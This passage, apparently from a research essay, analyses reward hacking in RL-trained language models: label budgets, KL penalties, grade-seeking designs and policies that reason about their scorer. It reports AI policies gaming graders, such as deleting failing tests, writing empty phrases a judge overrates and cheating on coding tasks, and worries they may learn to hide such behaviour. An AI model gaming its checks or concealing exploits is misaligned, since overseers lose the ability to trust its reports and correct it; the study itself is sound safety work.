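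Defenders of the argument accept that fresh labels help, but doubt there will be enough. The number needed depends on how well the reward model generalises from each correction. Suppose that 20 stylistic tricks can each be present or absent, and that many combinations fool the reward model. If each correction teaches it to ignore one trick wherever that trick appears, about 20 corrections would be enough. If each correction covers only the exact combination that people saw, the reward model could need up to 2²⁰ corrections, or about a million. In that case, developers might do better to drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human labels.

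Retraining scorers to resist attacks has had mixed results. Adv-RM found no further successful attacks after two rounds of retraining the reward model, but evolutionary search still fooled the fifteenth MNIST network trained on fooling images. Critics point out that training on human feedback already works commercially and seems to need fewer labels as models improve. But it may work today because models could nearly do the tasks before this training, and teaching them new abilities could require many more labels.

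Labels can also arrive too late. Tiwari and colleagues' policy settled on one empty sentence in fewer than 100 steps, so labels collected every 200 steps could have repaired the damage but not prevented it. Gleave suggests returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint from time to time and continuing its training with the latest version of the scorer. A stricter variant repeats the same stretch of training until people approve of the replies. The policy that developers keep has then never received a reward for the exploits that people caught. If each stretch takes four attempts, training needs about four times as many samples, and that ratio would be one way to measure how much extra training a scorer requires when it isn't robust.

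Fresh labels are less useful when people can't judge the replies. Scalable oversight is meant for such cases, but it relies on other AI systems that adversarial inputs may also fool. One possible solution is a model that outputs "I don't know" for suspicious inputs and passes them on for closer examination. Recognising a suspicious input should be easier than grading it correctly, but it is still hard.

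A KL penalty limits optimisation without new labels, and it works best against improbable text. Suppose the penalty keeps a policy within 10 nats of its reference policy. The string that gradient search found against Starling had a negative log-probability of about 1,340 nats, so the policy could write it in at most about 0.75% of replies. If the reference policy writes some other exploit once in a million replies, that exploit could make up about 76% of replies within the same 10 nats. Heavy-tailed scores would weaken the protection further, because even very rare exploits could then raise the average score by more than the KL penalty lowers it.

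The penalty also limits legitimate improvement. If the reference policy already has a skill and training only has to elicit it, a few nats may be enough. Some critics expect such small changes to be enough even for skills beyond human ability, because a model that predicts expert writing well may have to be more capable than the experts. If they are wrong, developers who want new abilities will have to let the policy move further from the reference, which also lets it find more exploits.

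### So the policy will cheat

Some alignment researchers accept that a search for high grades finds the grader's errors, but deny that a policy trained with grades must search this way. They object to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and aims only at a high grade from another part. This aim leads the system to look for the grader's mistakes, because a plan that exploits a large mistake can outscore every honest plan.

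Suppose a company wants software that works. A grade-seeking system could generate a million programs, predict the reviewer's grade for each, and submit the one with the highest predicted grade. Another system might test and repair its code because those habits earned rewards in training. It might still write a program that the reviewer overrates, but it wouldn't be searching for one.

The standard RL update uses only the scores of sampled replies, which supports part of this objection. Given the same random draws, two reward models that agree on every sampled reply will produce the same policy, even if one would have given a very high score to gibberish that was never sampled. A reward model used only to train a policy therefore doesn't have to score every possible reply correctly.

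The reward model still has to score the replies that the policy samples correctly, and these change during training. Tiwari and colleagues didn't build their policy to search for the highest-scoring answer, but rewards for slightly emptier solutions could have led it there step by step. The objection shows that a reward model doesn't need to be robust everywhere, but the policy can still learn to cheat on the replies it samples during training.

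Critics of the distinction add that an error during training can give a system the wrong aim. If a coding system deletes a failing test and the reviewer misses it, the reward strengthens the habit of deleting tests. The system may then keep deleting tests without aiming for high grades. Developers still face much the same problem, because the system now seeks outcomes that score well by its own standards and badly by theirs. Defenders reply that such a system has no reason to widen the gap between those standards, whereas a system that seeks high grades gains from every new error it can find.

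The critics also think a better grader could make grade-seeking designs safe. It could read the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan that depends on misleading it. This would work only if the grader gave at least one honest plan a higher grade than every misleading plan the system could find, including plans written to look honest.

The two designs are also hard to separate in practice, because a planner that keeps revising a plan as long as its own evaluation improves is optimising an evaluation too. Defenders of the distinction answer that such a planner considers only a few revisions at a time and can avoid lines of thought that it expects to mislead it.

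The more plans a system compares, the more it tends to overrate the one that looks best. If each plan's quality and the error in its evaluation are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the best-looking of five plans is overrated by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 3.4. Best-of-n is a simple grade-seeking design of this kind. But Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under RL too, so replacing an explicit search with training isn't a sufficient safeguard.

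People who agree that a policy will exploit its reward model can disagree about how much it matters. Some critics expect the policy to be merely bad at its job, which developers would notice early and have a commercial reason to fix. Gleave's side worries that once training has rewarded bad behaviour, later corrections might teach the policy to hide it instead of stopping. Adversarial examples don't help settle this, because they concern the scorer's mistakes and not what a policy learns from them.

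### Policies that reason about their scorer

Estimates of how soon training finds an exploit usually start from the probability that the policy writes it by chance. A policy that reasons before it answers can reach the same exploit by another route, by working out what the scorer is likely to reward. Leaving aside direct chance, the probability is then:

p = P(considers the scorer) · P(finds a working exploit, given that it does)

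Suppose the policy would write an exploit directly only once in a billion replies. With 512 samples per step, an exploit would appear about once every 2 million steps. Now suppose that one reply in 1,000 includes reasoning about the scorer, and that one in 100 of those replies contains a working exploit. Exploits would then appear once in 100,000 replies, or about once every 200 steps.

Reasoning also reduces the KL penalty on the exploit, if the reference policy can reason in the same way. With β = 0.1, the score advantage the exploit needs to dominate the optimum, β · ln(1/p), falls from about 2.1 points to 1.2. A more capable reference policy can therefore weaken the protection even though β is the same.

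Rewarding a successful exploit reinforces both the exploit and the reasoning that led to it. After people correct the reward model with fresh labels, that exploit stops working, but the policy may still reason about its scorer more often than before and try a different exploit. Corrections would have to discourage that reasoning or come faster than the policy finds new exploits.

How well a policy can exploit a scorer depends on the information it has about it. Gleave describes a range from general knowledge of how evaluations work, through query access, to full access to the weights. He warns against relying on secrecy, since people have often fooled systems whose details they didn't know.

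A small example from Go shows that someone who understands an attack can succeed where a fixed version of it mostly fails. When Gleave's team used their trained opponent, unchanged, against another program, Leela Zero, it won only about 3% of games. A human player on the team adapted the strategy after a few games and then won frequently, though this was one skilled person who had set out to win.

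Evidence from language models is less direct. BITE, which uses a language model to edit answers, needed far fewer queries than the search through a word list, but that search had the harder task of finding a single phrase to use on every summary. BITE was also built to attack, so its success is evidence that a language model can fool a scorer, but it doesn't show whether a policy trained for another purpose would do so.

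Some exploits take little reasoning to find because policies have already learned them. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, a Llama model cheated on 3.8% of coding tasks before any RL. At that rate, a batch of 512 attempts would contain about 19 examples. Lyu and colleagues' policy wrote the empty phrases its judge rated most highly about once in 9,200 answers. Text about programming contains many ways to get past a test, which may explain part of the difference. RL's search is guided from the start by whatever the policy has learned about how people game their evaluations.

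How often a policy cheats doesn't show whether it reasoned about its scorer or just repeated a familiar trick. A direct test would be to train copies of one policy on the same scorer, giving some an accurate description of the scorer in the prompt, some a false description, and the rest none. If reasoning matters, the copies with the accurate description should find the exploit in fewer samples, and those with the false one should try exploits that don't work.
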